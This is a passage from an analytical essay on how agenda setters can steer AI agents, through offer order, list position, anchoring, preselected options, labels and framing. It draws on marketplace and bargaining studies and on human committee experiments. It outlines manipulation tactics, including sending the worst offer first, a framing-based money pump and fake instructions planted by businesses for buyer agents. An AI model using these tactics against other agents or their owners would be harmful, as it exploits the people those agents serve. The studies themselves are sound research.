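An option's position in a list is different from its order of arrival. An agent reading a list can see every option before it chooses, but an agent that receives offers one at a time may choose before it has seen the rest.

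### A simulated market

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested the two separately. The team, mostly at Microsoft, built a simulated market in which AI agents represent both customers and businesses. A customer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives proposals and pays for the one it accepts. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one version and contractors in the other.

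Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. A purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the items' average price to the customer, and any other purchase was worth nothing. Suppose a customer wants outdoor seating and a dish that costs $11 on average. Buying the dish for $9 gains the customer $13 if the restaurant has outdoor seating and loses them $9 if it doesn't. The agents were told to find a business that met all the requirements at the lowest price.

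GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for their customers when the software gave them the three best-matching businesses.

Bansal and colleagues tested list position with three identical businesses, varying only their order in the search results. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, chose the business listed third 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for contractors.

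Order of arrival had a much larger effect. Depending on the model and the market, agents chose the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 was the least affected, but it still chose the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third contractor's 13.3%. Bansal and colleagues describe the advantage of responding first as 10- to 30-fold, though for GPT-4.1 in this case it was 4.5-fold.

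### Why the first offer wins

Bansal and colleagues conclude that the agents were "satisficing", or taking the first acceptable offer without comparing it with others. This is the successive procedure, and it gives whoever controls the order a lot of power. Suppose three acceptable offers would leave the agent's owner $10, $20 and $30 better off. An agent that takes the first acceptable offer gains $20 on average if the offers arrive in random order, but only $10 if the setter sends the worst one first.

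They also say that the agents anchored on the first proposal, which is a different explanation from satisficing. An anchored agent reads the later offers but judges them against the first, while a satisficing agent never considers them. Making an agent collect all the offers before choosing would therefore stop it from satisficing but might not stop it from anchoring.

The agents may also have had good reasons to take the first proposal. They had to fetch new messages, so some may have paid before a second proposal arrived, and a buyer who doesn't know whether another offer is coming has reason to accept a good one. If the competing offers were equally good, taking the first left the customer no worse off, and an evaluator with perfectly consistent preferences would keep it if it switched only for a better offer.

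Another of their experiments suggests that the habit can hurt customers. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (using minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents with more results contacted more unsuitable businesses, so their early proposals were worse. But most models contacted only a few businesses however many were listed, and they may simply have handled the longer lists poorly.

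The closest retest on newer models uses search results instead of offers. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, asked ten models questions about fictional people and events, such as who directed a certain symposium. The first page of results contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one irrelevant document. The researchers swapped the two documents that supported an answer and measured how much more often a model answered wrongly when the misleading one came first. They then repeated the test with all the relevant documents in the prompt, so the model didn't have to search.

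| Model | Increase when searching (percentage points) | Increase with all documents in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 |

When the models searched, order had a clear effect on nine of the ten, and the other, Claude Fable 5, had too many missing responses to tell. When they had everything at once, order had a clear effect on only one. GLM-5's small increase is weak evidence that it resists the effect of order, because it declined to pick an answer in 89% of the searches.

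However, the two tests weren't equally difficult. In Xiao and Yu's example, three documents support the right answer and two support the wrong one, so a model given all five can follow the majority. A model that had to search could use its tools only three times. If it searched once and opened two documents, it might see one on each side, and then their order could decide its answer.

The searches also suggest that different models make this mistake for different reasons. With the misleading document first, Opus 5 opened the document supporting the right answer in 58 trials and never gave the wrong answer in those trials. It gave the wrong answer in 43% of the 142 trials where it didn't open that document, which looks like satisficing. GPT-5.6 Sol opened that document in 193 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of them, which looks more like anchoring.

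### Place in a list

Bansal and colleagues' finding that the stronger models ignored list position doesn't hold on shopping pages. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to buy everyday products, such as staplers and toothpaste, from a mock online shop. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four. The researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and tags.

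All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 also favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle columns and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. The researchers estimate that if Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it would choose the same product about five times as often in the middle of the top row.

We can also express this as a price. In their statistical model of Claude Sonnet 4's choices, being in the top row adds 1.224 to a product's utility, and the price subtracts 1.623 times its natural logarithm. Moving up a row therefore makes up for multiplying the price by

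e^(1.224 / 1.623) ≈ 2.1.

A seller in the top row could charge about twice as much as one in the bottom row and be just as likely to make the sale. The figure is similar for GPT-4.1, but for Gemini 2.5 Flash, moving from the bottom row to the top is worth only about 17% of the price.

Both studies tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the difference probably comes from the task. In the simulated market, the list showed only which businesses an agent could contact, and the agent later chose from their proposals. In the shop, the agent chose directly from the list, with no instructions about what its owner wanted. More specific instructions might make an agent depend less on position. However, telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and some of the effect remained when they were also told to prioritise price.

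The bias persisted when Allouah and colleagues replaced the page with a plain text list, so it doesn't come only from how the models process images. It can also reverse between versions of a model. An early version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row and the official release favoured the top, so a setter who learned to exploit one version would have to start again with the next.

On questions with a right answer, position bias has shrunk. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models the same multiple-choice exam four times, with the correct answer always at A, then always at B, and so on. They measured the gap between each model's best and worst scores. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, had a gap of 56.9 points under one way of asking the questions. When the models reasoned step by step in English, the gap was 3.6 points for GPT-5.2 and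 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4. Models that reason at length before answering showed almost no position bias.

But GPT-5.2's gap rose to 20.8 points in Chinese, even with step-by-step reasoning. Position also affects a model less when it can identify the right answer than when it is choosing between similar staplers, and an agenda setter can choose to offer similar options.

### The first number

Anchoring is the tendency of a first number to pull later judgments towards it. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, had language models haggle over a camera. The seller opened at $550 or at $520, or the buyer made the first offer. These were the average prices they agreed on:

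| Buyer | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

Raising the seller's opening price by $30 raised the final price by between $5.40 and $14.80. This may have a simpler explanation than anchoring, since a buyer who meets the seller partway will pay more whenever the seller starts higher. Two of the buyers did best when they made the first offer, but Gemini 1.5 Flash did worst when it made the first offer. These models were already old when the study appeared.

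In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) studied newer models in a market with 11 buyers and 11 sellers. Each buyer had a private maximum price and each seller a private minimum. They took turns posting offers that everyone could see, and any of them could accept the other side's best offer. Opening offers varied widely on the side that moved first, while the other side's clustered around the first offer.

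With GPT-5.4, the side that moved second gave up almost everything. If a seller opened, the first buyer to respond nearly always bid the most it was allowed to pay, leaving itself no profit if a seller accepted, even though it could have started lower and raised its bid later. With GPT-5.4 mini, the first side sometimes conceded everything while the second held out for a profit. The researchers didn't set the opening prices, so the experiment shows a difference between moving first and second more clearly than it shows the effect of a particular opening price.

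AI judges can also anchor on earlier evaluations. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight models gave lower scores when the prompt included information about an earlier evaluation. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell the most, by about 0.7 points. The prompts also differed in other ways, so the earlier score may not explain the whole drop. Still, if panel members see each other's scores, the first judge may have too much influence.

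It is unclear whether better reasoning reduces anchoring. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Takenami and colleagues in which reasoning models anchored less in price negotiations. It also describes a 2026 study by Lou and Sun in which stronger GPT models kept anchoring even when told to ignore the anchor. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), the reasoning version of a model was never the less biased one. Asking models to restate the anchor before answering reduced its average effect on all five questions, but five questions are too few to be confident that this works.

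Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers test for anchoring. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) tests it in 2,430 ways, combining nine models with different prompts, anchors, questions and rules for handling extreme answers, to show that such choices can lead researchers to different conclusions.

### Preselected options and suggestions

The storage vendor gained from a bad default because rejecting its offer would have left the agent with very little. Preselecting an option can sway an agent even when the agent loses nothing by declining.

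*LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) tested this with a game that other researchers had designed for people. Players choose between baskets that contain hidden quantities of several prizes, and the prizes are worth different numbers of points. Players can pay to reveal a quantity before choosing. In some rounds, the game first offered them the basket with the most prizes, regardless of what the prizes were worth. They could decline and play as usual.

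People chose this basket 88% of the time when the game offered it first and 51% of the time when it didn't. When it was offered first, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini chose it almost every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose it about as often as people did.

Accepting the preselected basket made sense because it was usually good. It raised people's average score from 161 to 175 points and GPT-4o mini's from 143 to 180. But the models checked so little that a setter with different interests could exploit them by preselecting a worse basket.

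In another version, the game suggested a basket at the start of the round. People took the suggestion 37% of the time, and the models took it 62% to 99% of the time. When the suggestion came after the player had chosen, people switched 34% of the time. Most models switched more often, sometimes to a worse basket, but o3-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash switched about 15% of the time.

Asking the models to reason step by step, or showing them examples of human play, changed their choices but didn't remove the effect. These models are now old, and published retests of preselection on 2026 models are hard to find.

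### Labels and wording

A label can change a choice by giving the agent information or merely by how it sounds. In Allouah and colleagues' shop, an "Overall Pick" tag raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 24% with Claude Sonnet 4, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" tag lowered it to between 8% and 9%. An agent that knows nothing else about the shop could reasonably treat the shop's recommendation as evidence of quality. But the shop decides which products get the tag, so it can easily steer the agent.

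Sellers can also rewrite their own descriptions. Allouah and colleagues asked a language model to make one product's description more appealing to an AI buyer without inventing any features. This significantly raised the product's sales in only a quarter of cases, but one iPhone cover gained 23.6 percentage points of market share with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

How often a phrase wins can hide how strongly it sways a model's choice. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, gave models pairs of closely matched products, added a sentence to one or changed its wording, and raised its price until the models chose it only half the time. At equal prices, the models chose the altered product at least 95% of the time with six of these changes, but the price increases needed to cancel them out ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. With the strongest, a seller could charge about $121 for headphones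 that competed with a similar $100 pair and still have the models choose them half the time.

One of the largest increases came from wording that added no information. The models preferred a product described as "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" to one described as "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". Most of the models were older, such as GPT-4o. Buecheler and colleagues also tested Jev, a model that gives a probability for each choice instead of writing an answer. Most of the sentences did not sway it, but the strongest claims about popularity did.

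Newer models resist some outright deception. Bansal and colleagues had businesses advertise invented awards and customer numbers, frighten customers about competitors, or insert fake instructions for the agent. Several of these tactics worked on GPT-4o, but none had more than a minimal effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Accurate information about popularity still influences recent models. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had agents choose songs by title, read the lyrics and decide which to recommend. Showing some agents how many earlier agents had recommended each song changed the overall pattern of recommendations in all 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though reasoning models generally changed less. In 12 of the 13, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later success better than its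 popularity among agents who saw no counts did. An agenda setter who can arrange the first few votes may therefore influence many later ones. DeGov's delegate has a similar weakness because its rules make it partly follow the votes already cast.

A setter who controls the wording in every round could build a money pump even if the agent's underlying preferences contain no cycle. Suppose an agent owns headphones that the setter describes by how many buyers return them. For $5, the setter offers to swap them for an equally good pair, described by how many buyers keep them. If the agent accepts, the setter switches the two descriptions and offers to swap back for another $5. An agent that remembered the first description would see that both pairs have the same return rate, but one that judged each offer only as presented could keep paying.

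## What experiments with human committees found

Researchers have tested agenda control on human committees since the 1970s. One of the earliest tests was a real vote. Charles Plott and Michael Levine belonged to a large flying club that was about to choose a new fleet of aircraft. They cared which planes the club bought and had a chance to shape the agenda, as they explain in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978).

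### The flying club

Earlier discussions had reduced hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly about those. They planned to meet once and decide by majority vote. The members couldn't vote on every pair of fleets, so Levine and Plott broke the choice into smaller questions, such as how many planes the club should own and of which types. Each answer ruled out the fleets that didn't fit it. The two men chose the questions and their order to lead the club towards the fleet they wanted.

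According to their 1977 account, the chairman tried to change the order of the questions during the meeting but didn't succeed. The club ended up with a fleet that would have lost a direct vote against the Condorcet winner, the fleet that would have beaten each of the others one on one.

Unlike the secretary who wanted a café, Levine and Plott didn't need a majority cycle to get the outcome they wanted, because their members never compared two complete fleets until most of the fleets had been eliminated.

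### Why votes between sets can eliminate a Condorcet winner

Suppose the reading-room club adds a fourth option, a games room, and its members now have these preferences:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | café | games room | gym | reading room |
| Omar | gym | games room | reading room | café |
| Tess | reading room | games room | café | gym |

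The games room is the Condorcet winner, since it beats each of the others by two votes to one. But the secretary still wants a café, and first asks whether the club should pay for building work. The café and the gym need it, while the games room and the reading room don't. Ruth and Omar vote yes because their favourites need building work, and their votes eliminate the games room. Ruth and Tess then choose the café over the gym.

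This plan relies on Omar voting for the set that contains his favourite. He might instead vote against the set that contains his last choice, the café. The club would then reject the building work and choose the games room over the reading room. A myopic voter has no single obvious way to compare two sets, so the secretary has to guess which rule Omar will follow.

Plott and Levine modeled this uncertainty by giving each member a probability of following each of several rules. A member might choose the set with the best option, avoid the set with the worst one, or choose the set that is better on average.

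A large committee can be easier to predict than a small one. Suppose there are seven members with each of the three rankings, and each of the seven who share Omar's ranking has a 70% chance of voting for the set with his favourite. The secretary needs at least four of those seven votes and has about an 87% chance of getting them, compared with 70% when the outcome depends on Omar's vote alone.

### Four agendas in the laboratory

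The flying club was a single case, and members might have chosen the same fleet under another agenda. Plott and Levine therefore tested their model in the laboratory, where 21 people chose among five options under each of four agendas. In such experiments, researchers know how each participant ranks the options because they pay participants different amounts for different outcomes.

Three of the four agendas led to the predicted outcome. With the fourth, a straw vote changed the result. A straw vote is an informal poll that shows members what the others want, which helps them predict the later votes. In the example above, it could have shown Omar that the café would win if he voted for building work, and the games room would win if he voted against it.

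Plott and Levine concluded that the flying club's decision was no accident, but that their principles for predicting an agenda's influence still needed improvement. Four trials can show that an agenda can change a group's decision, but they provide much less evidence about how reliably a setter could do so, especially if members can talk to each other first.

Holt and Anderson (1999), in *Agendas and Strategic Voting*, turned the effect into a classroom exercise. Students vote on which projects to fund, and different agendas lead them through a majority cycle and into overspending. In the discussion afterwards, they can work out how to manipulate the result through the agenda or their own votes.

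### How often people look ahead

The straw vote matters only if some members think about later votes. Many theorists had assumed that legislators and school board members routinely do this. Herzberg and Wilson (1988), in *Results on Sophisticated Voting in an Experimental Setting*, noted that little evidence supported this assumption and tested it with a simplified agenda. Their results contradicted the claim that everyone looks ahead.

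Experience seems to help committee members vote strategically. Eckel and Holt (1989), in *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments*, gave committees a fixed agenda of two-way votes. Members voted myopically at first, but more of them voted strategically as they gained experience.

Eckel and Holt also compared telling members how many of them had each set of preferences with keeping the same preferences from one meeting to the next. Either might help members look ahead, but keeping the preferences the same did more to encourage strategic voting. In principle, a member who knows everyone's preferences can work out the later votes without having seen them, but these members seem to have learned more from seeing the same situation repeated.

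Information about other voters can still matter. In *Information and Strategic Voting*, Tyszler and Schram had voters choose among three options in a single vote, where the option with the most votes won and majority cycles were possible. Some voters abandoned their favourite to help their second choice, and how many did so depended partly on what they knew about other voters' preferences. However, they didn't have to reason backwards through a series of decisions, because there was only one vote.

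Another experiment had members vote on how to distribute benefits among themselves. When enough money was at stake, nearly half the rounds fitted the predictions for voters who look ahead. Surprisingly, participants who were better at reasoning backwards were no more likely to vote this way. But they were more likely to understand the power of setting the agenda, and participants who disliked risk were willing to pay more for that power.

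A vote can fit look-ahead even if the voter didn't look ahead. In the original café vote, Ruth would support the gym against the reading room and Tess would oppose it, whether or not they considered the next proposal. Only Omar's vote would show whether he had looked ahead. An experiment that counted all three votes would therefore find that two-thirds of them fitted look-ahead even if every member was myopic.

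People may also foresee the later votes and still not choose as the theory predicts. When members vote one after another on a single question and know each other's preferences, the majority should always get what it wants if voters reason backwards from the last vote. In one experiment that compared this procedure with simultaneous voting, participants strayed far from this strategy, and the majority did not get its way significantly more often. Members seemed to react emotionally to earlier votes.

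### What the setter has to know

According to Eckel and Holt, a setter in their kind of committee can control the outcome if it knows whether members are myopic or strategic. The club's original three options show what happens when the setter guesses wrong. For each order of votes, only one member would vote differently after looking ahead:

| First vote, with the winner facing the remaining option | Member who matters | Result if that member is myopic | Result if that member looks ahead |
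|---|---|---|---|
| Reading room against gym | Omar | café | reading room |
| Reading room against café | Tess | gym | café |
| Gym against café | Ruth | reading room | gym |

The secretary's original plan, which starts with the gym, produces a café only if Omar is myopic. Starting with the café works only if Tess looks ahead and votes for it to avoid ending up with a gym. If she is myopic, she votes for the reading room, which then loses to the gym.

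Suppose each member looks ahead with probability p, independently of the others. Starting with the gym produces a café with probability 1 − p, and starting with the café produces one with probability p. The secretary should start with the gym when p is below one half and with the café when p is above it. At p = 1/2, each order works half the time. The setter is therefore weakest when members are hard to predict, and would do better against a committee that always looked ahead.

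If the secretary knows which members look ahead, it fails only when Omar looks ahead and Tess doesn't, which has probability p(1 − p). At p = 1/2, this knowledge raises its chance of success from 50% to 75%.

The setter's problem gets harder as members gain experience, because p changes. An agenda that works on a new committee may fail after a few meetings, and one designed for strategic voters may fail on beginners. Eckel and Holt's results suggest that p changes sooner when members face the same choice repeatedly, so a setter may do better with a new issue or new members each time.

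These calculations also assume that the setter can only reorder the votes in an amendment procedure. Much of the theory relies on the same assumption to conclude that a setter has nearly dictatorial power over sincere voters and much less over strategic ones. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* objects that real legislatures, including the US Congress, often use other types of agenda. If the setter can choose from all the types that common parliamentary practice allows, it regains some influence, even over strategic voters.

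### When the order should make no difference

The order of votes matters in the club because the result of one vote determines which options members choose between in the next. If members instead vote on several independent proposals, any combination of which can pass, the order shouldn't matter to members who care only about their own payoffs.

*Agenda control as a cheap talk game* (Casella, 2011) tested whether a chair's control over the order of proposals changes the results. Each committee member had one vote on every proposal, plus a bonus vote to use on any one of them. Either a chair or a random device chose the order. The bonus vote affected the results, but the chair's control of the order did not, and members earned practically the same whether the chair or the random device chose it.

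Members had little opportunity to trade votes. Their preferences were private and the ballot was secret, so they didn't know who wanted what or who had helped them. Chairs used the order of proposals to signal which ones mattered most to them.

Fischbacher and Schudy (2020), in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, studied three-member committees in which everyone knew everyone's preferences. Each committee voted on three proposals. Each proposal gave a different member 6 points and took 2 points from each of the other two.

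If every proposal passed, each member would gain 6 and lose 4, for a net gain of 2. But selfish members would reject all three. When the third proposal comes up, the other two members have nothing to gain from helping, so they vote no. Knowing this, the third member has no reason to support the second proposal, and the first fails for the same reason.

The researchers used data from 225 participants at the University of Konstanz. Each took part in 12 rounds, with new committees each time so that nobody could build a reputation. In some sessions a computer chose the order at random, and in others a chair did. The ballot was either secret or open. These were the percentages of members who voted for a proposal that would cost them points:

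| Order and ballot | First proposal | Second proposal | Third proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, secret ballot | 35% | 22% | 10% |
| Chair's order, secret ballot | 45% | 32% | 20% |
| Random order, open ballot | 67% | 40% | 15% |
| Chair's order, open ballot | 75% | 51% | 28% |

Members supported early proposals in the hope that the people they helped would later help them. This didn't work with a secret ballot. Even when a chair chose the order, members whose proposals came second lost an average of 0.05 points by supporting the first one. With an open ballot, they gained 2.40 points, because the member who benefited from the first proposal could see who had supported it. That member supported the second proposal in fewer than 5% of cases when its beneficiary hadn't supported the first.

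Chairs took advantage of this pattern by putting their own proposal first in 61% of rounds, second in 31% and last in 8%. They put it first more often as the experiment went on.

Other members did little to punish chairs who put their own proposals first. In open ballots, when a chair's own proposal came first, 87% of the members whose proposals came second voted for it, as did 60% of those whose proposals came last. When the computer chose the order, the figures were 79% and 56%. In secret ballots, chairs' proposals passed 60% of the time when they came first, compared with 57% for first proposals in a random order. Since it made little difference whether a chair or the computer had put a proposal first, the chair's main advantage was being able to go first every time, instead of a third of the time as in a random order.

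But chairs were also more likely than other members to support later proposals after their own had passed. In secret ballots, chairs whose proposals had come first and passed voted for the second proposal 46% of the time and the third 48% of the time. Other members in the same position did so 30% and 13% of the time. Committees with chairs also passed more proposals, and each proposal that passed added 2 points to the committee's total.

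Myopic evaluators would have rejected all three proposals, whatever the order. The chair couldn't have used its position against them, but each would also have missed the 2 points it could have gained if all three had passed. The chair's advantage in this experiment came from members who looked beyond the current vote and trusted others to return a favour.

### Committees that don't follow the theory

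The first experiments on majority rule tested whether a committee chooses the Condorcet winner when there is one. Palfrey (2014) explains in *Experiments in Political Economy* that this was hard to test because "majority rule" does not specify who can make proposals, how members can amend them or whether a chair decides who speaks. Researchers had to choose these rules themselves. The theories they tested predicted outcomes well in some committees and badly in others, depending partly on the rules chosen.

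According to Palfrey, these experiments gave the first direct evidence that procedures affect committee decisions. Historical comparisons can't isolate the effect of a legislature's rules, because legislatures also differ in many other ways. In a laboratory, researchers can give two committees the same preferences and change only the rules.

Committees without a Condorcet winner made more orderly choices than the theorems about majority cycles might suggest. In an influential experiment published in 1978, Morris Fiorina and Plott had small committees choose a point on a two-dimensional grid. The committees' choices clustered even when no point could beat all the others. But any member could make a proposal, so no single setter could lead the committee along a majority path.

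Fairness may explain some results that seem to confirm a theory's predictions. In another experiment from 1978, Mark Isaac and Plott gave one member sole power to propose decisions, which took effect only if a majority agreed. The outcomes were much closer to the *core* than to the predictions of competing theories. The core is the set of outcomes that no group with the power to change them would want to change. However, the core outcome also seemed fair to some people, so members might have chosen it for that reason. Eavey and Miller later found that a setter with a monopoly on proposals could bargain but not dictate, which suggests that a concern for fairness can limit a setter's power.

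Setters can't always exploit voters who know less than they do, either. Lupia (1994) tested this with a fully informed setter who had a monopoly on proposals. Under conditions that often hold in real referendums, voters could still vote effectively without becoming fully informed. In Lupia's theory, they can learn from clues such as how much the setter was willing to spend to get a proposal onto the ballot. A setter who spends a lot must expect to gain a lot, so voters can infer something about how far the proposal would move policy.

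In Oregon's school budget votes, people could see the threat of closure without predicting anyone else's vote. The flying club's members would have had to work out how each answer about planes would affect the choices still to come. Most people in Eckel and Holt's committees didn't start reasoning this way until they had some practice.

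## Whether current AI systems look ahead

An AI evaluator in Omar's position could vote for the gym for three reasons. It may be unable to work out that a gym leads to a café. It may be able to work this out but do so only when asked. Or its deployment may prevent it from looking ahead, for example by showing it only the current proposal. These reasons call for different remedies, but the vote alone doesn't show which one applies.

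To look ahead, Omar only has to compare a few pairs of options, given everyone's rankings and the order of votes. A leading model could very likely do this if asked. But published tests of this exact problem are hard to find, so most of the evidence comes from board games, repeated games and practical tasks.

### Planning that doesn't reach the decision

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 models play four-in-a-row, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a small board, each trying to get four in a line. For the 14 models whose full written reasoning was available, they used GPT-5 to turn each reasoning trace into a tree of the moves the model had considered.

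The models looked no more than 1.8 moves ahead on average, counting both players' moves. Earlier research estimated that people look between 4 and 6 moves ahead, though it inferred this from the moves they played. Omar would need to look three moves ahead: his own vote on the gym, the secretary's next proposal and the vote on the café.

The models also made little use of the deeper moves they considered. Chen and colleagues tried to predict each choice from the tree with two formulas. One scored each move only by the position right after it, and the other worked backwards from the deepest positions. The first predicted choices better for every model they fitted. When the two gave different predictions, the first was right 1,236 times and the second 512 times.

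With three of the models, the researchers then deleted parts of the reasoning and had the model choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of cases. Restoring only the passages about the move's immediate result cut this to between 2.5% and 4.5%, and restoring the passages about later moves made almost no further difference.

This evidence comes from one game. The analysis also leaves out GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which played in the tournament, because their developers release only summaries of the models' reasoning. And a model that is bad at predicting long sequences of moves may be sensible to ignore them.

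In small models, internal activity can also indicate a better action than the one the model chooses. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, studied two Qwen2.5 models and GPT-OSS-20B as they crossed a grid with obstacles or shopped on a simulated website. The researchers trained a simple probe to predict from a model's internal activity which action would lead to the best result. On the grid, the probe was right and the model wrong in 34% to 58% of positions, while the reverse happened in under 2%. In the shop, the figures were 40% to 44% and 8% to 13%. However, a probe can extract information that the model never uses, so these results don't prove that the models evaluated the actions and then ignored the answer.

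The newest models tested are those in *Bellman Language Models* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026). In a telephone support task, where an agent finds faults by asking a customer to check one setting at a time, Claude Opus 5.5 tended to ask about the most common fault only after asking about faults that never occurred. In a simulated coding task, Vatsa and Eiers asked a language model to estimate the probabilities of different outcomes and gave its estimates to a standard planning algorithm. Using these estimates, the algorithm made decisions as good as those it made with the true probabilities, and better than the model's own decisions. The model could therefore estimate the probabilities well enough for good planning, but didn't make the best use of its estimates.

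Opus 5.5 still solved 96% of the support tasks on its own. In those tasks, the order of the checks matters little as long as the agent eventually makes them all. An agenda setter would look for tasks where order matters a great deal.

### Games with a known last round

Researchers often test backward induction with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each scores more points in that round by defecting, whatever the other does. Players who care only about their own points should therefore defect in the last round if they know it is the last. If both expect this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

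Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play this and similar games, and told them how many rounds there would be. In the ten-round games, three of the models behaved very differently:

| Model | Cooperation in early rounds | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% or more in round 1 | 57% |
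| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% in round 1, above 54% through round 9 | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | below 3% | below 3% |

GPT-5 Nano defects every time. A player using perfect backward induction would do this, but so would a completely myopic player, who considers only the current round.

Gemini 3 Pro's play is better evidence of look-ahead. Its opponents were fixed programs, including tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move. The most profitable plan against tit-for-tat in Affonso's version of the game is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. Gemini may have followed such a plan, or it may only have responded to the lack of punishment after the last round.

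Claude Opus 4.6 gave up points by cooperating at the end, but it may have done so knowingly. Its explanations mention fairness and mutual benefit, and Affonso can't tell whether it valued cooperation for its own sake or didn't apply backward induction. The newer models also played each opponent only once per game, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Older models seem to have responded to the kind of game they were playing without working out what to do in a particular round. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models in a game where players could pay into a fund that benefited the whole group. The models paid in more when the game had no fixed end than when it did. But they didn't cut their payments in a round they knew was the last, although keeping the money would have earned them more.

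### Voting and ranking strategically

An evaluator that looks ahead must sometimes vote against its favourite option. Suppose a model prefers a reading room to a gym and a gym to a café. Four other voters split evenly between the gym and the café, and the café wins ties. If the model votes for the reading room, the gym and the café tie and the café wins, so the model should vote for the gym.

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 600 such elections across five voting rules, each with five voters and three to five options. In half of them, the model can get a better result by misstating its preferences. A program called an oracle tries every ballot the model could cast, up to 120, and records which ones would improve the result. This lets researchers score a ballot exactly without judging the model's explanation.

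Each election comes with four prompts. The *sincere* prompt tells the model to vote according to its true preferences, and the *strategic* prompt tells it to get the best winner it can. The *civic* prompt says that honest voting is important. The *expert* prompt tells the model that it is a specialist in voting theory and must find the best ballot.

The benchmark has baselines but apparently no published results for language models yet. When a profitable ballot exists, a voter who picks ballots at random finds one 22% of the time. The random voter also misstates its preferences in 93% of the elections where doing so can't help. A skilled strategic voter would have to find profitable ballots much more often and misstate its preferences much less often when doing so can't help.

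Even with results, the benchmark would be better evidence of whether models can vote strategically than of whether they do so unprompted. Every prompt either encourages honesty or asks for the best outcome, and none simply states the model's preferences and asks for a vote. The model also sees all the other ballots and votes only once, so it never has to predict a later proposal.

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested GPT-5.2 (with its reasoning mode off) and Gemini 2.5 Flash on a related task, in which agents rank the places they want and a fixed procedure assigns the places. Five agents applied for five places, such as jobs or school places, and knew everyone's preferences.

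One procedure was *deferred acceptance*, in which applicants apply in the order of their lists and each place provisionally keeps the best applicant so far. An applicant can never gain by submitting a false list under this procedure, but in an earlier experiment only 45% to 55% of people submitted truthful ones. The share was 65% to 70% under a modified version in which a false list sometimes helps the applicant. Hoshino and colleagues found that the AI agents were truthful substantially more often than people under both procedures.

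The agents' honesty doesn't seem to come from working out when lying would help them. Under a third procedure, top trading cycles, an applicant always does best by submitting a truthful list, and truthful lists always lead to an efficient result, meaning nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. In some of the job-market tests, fewer than half of the results were efficient, so in most of those runs at least one agent must have submitted a false list, although it had nothing to gain.

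Truthful agents suit a procedure designed for them, but an agenda setter can also predict, and therefore exploit, them more easily.

### What the deployment hides

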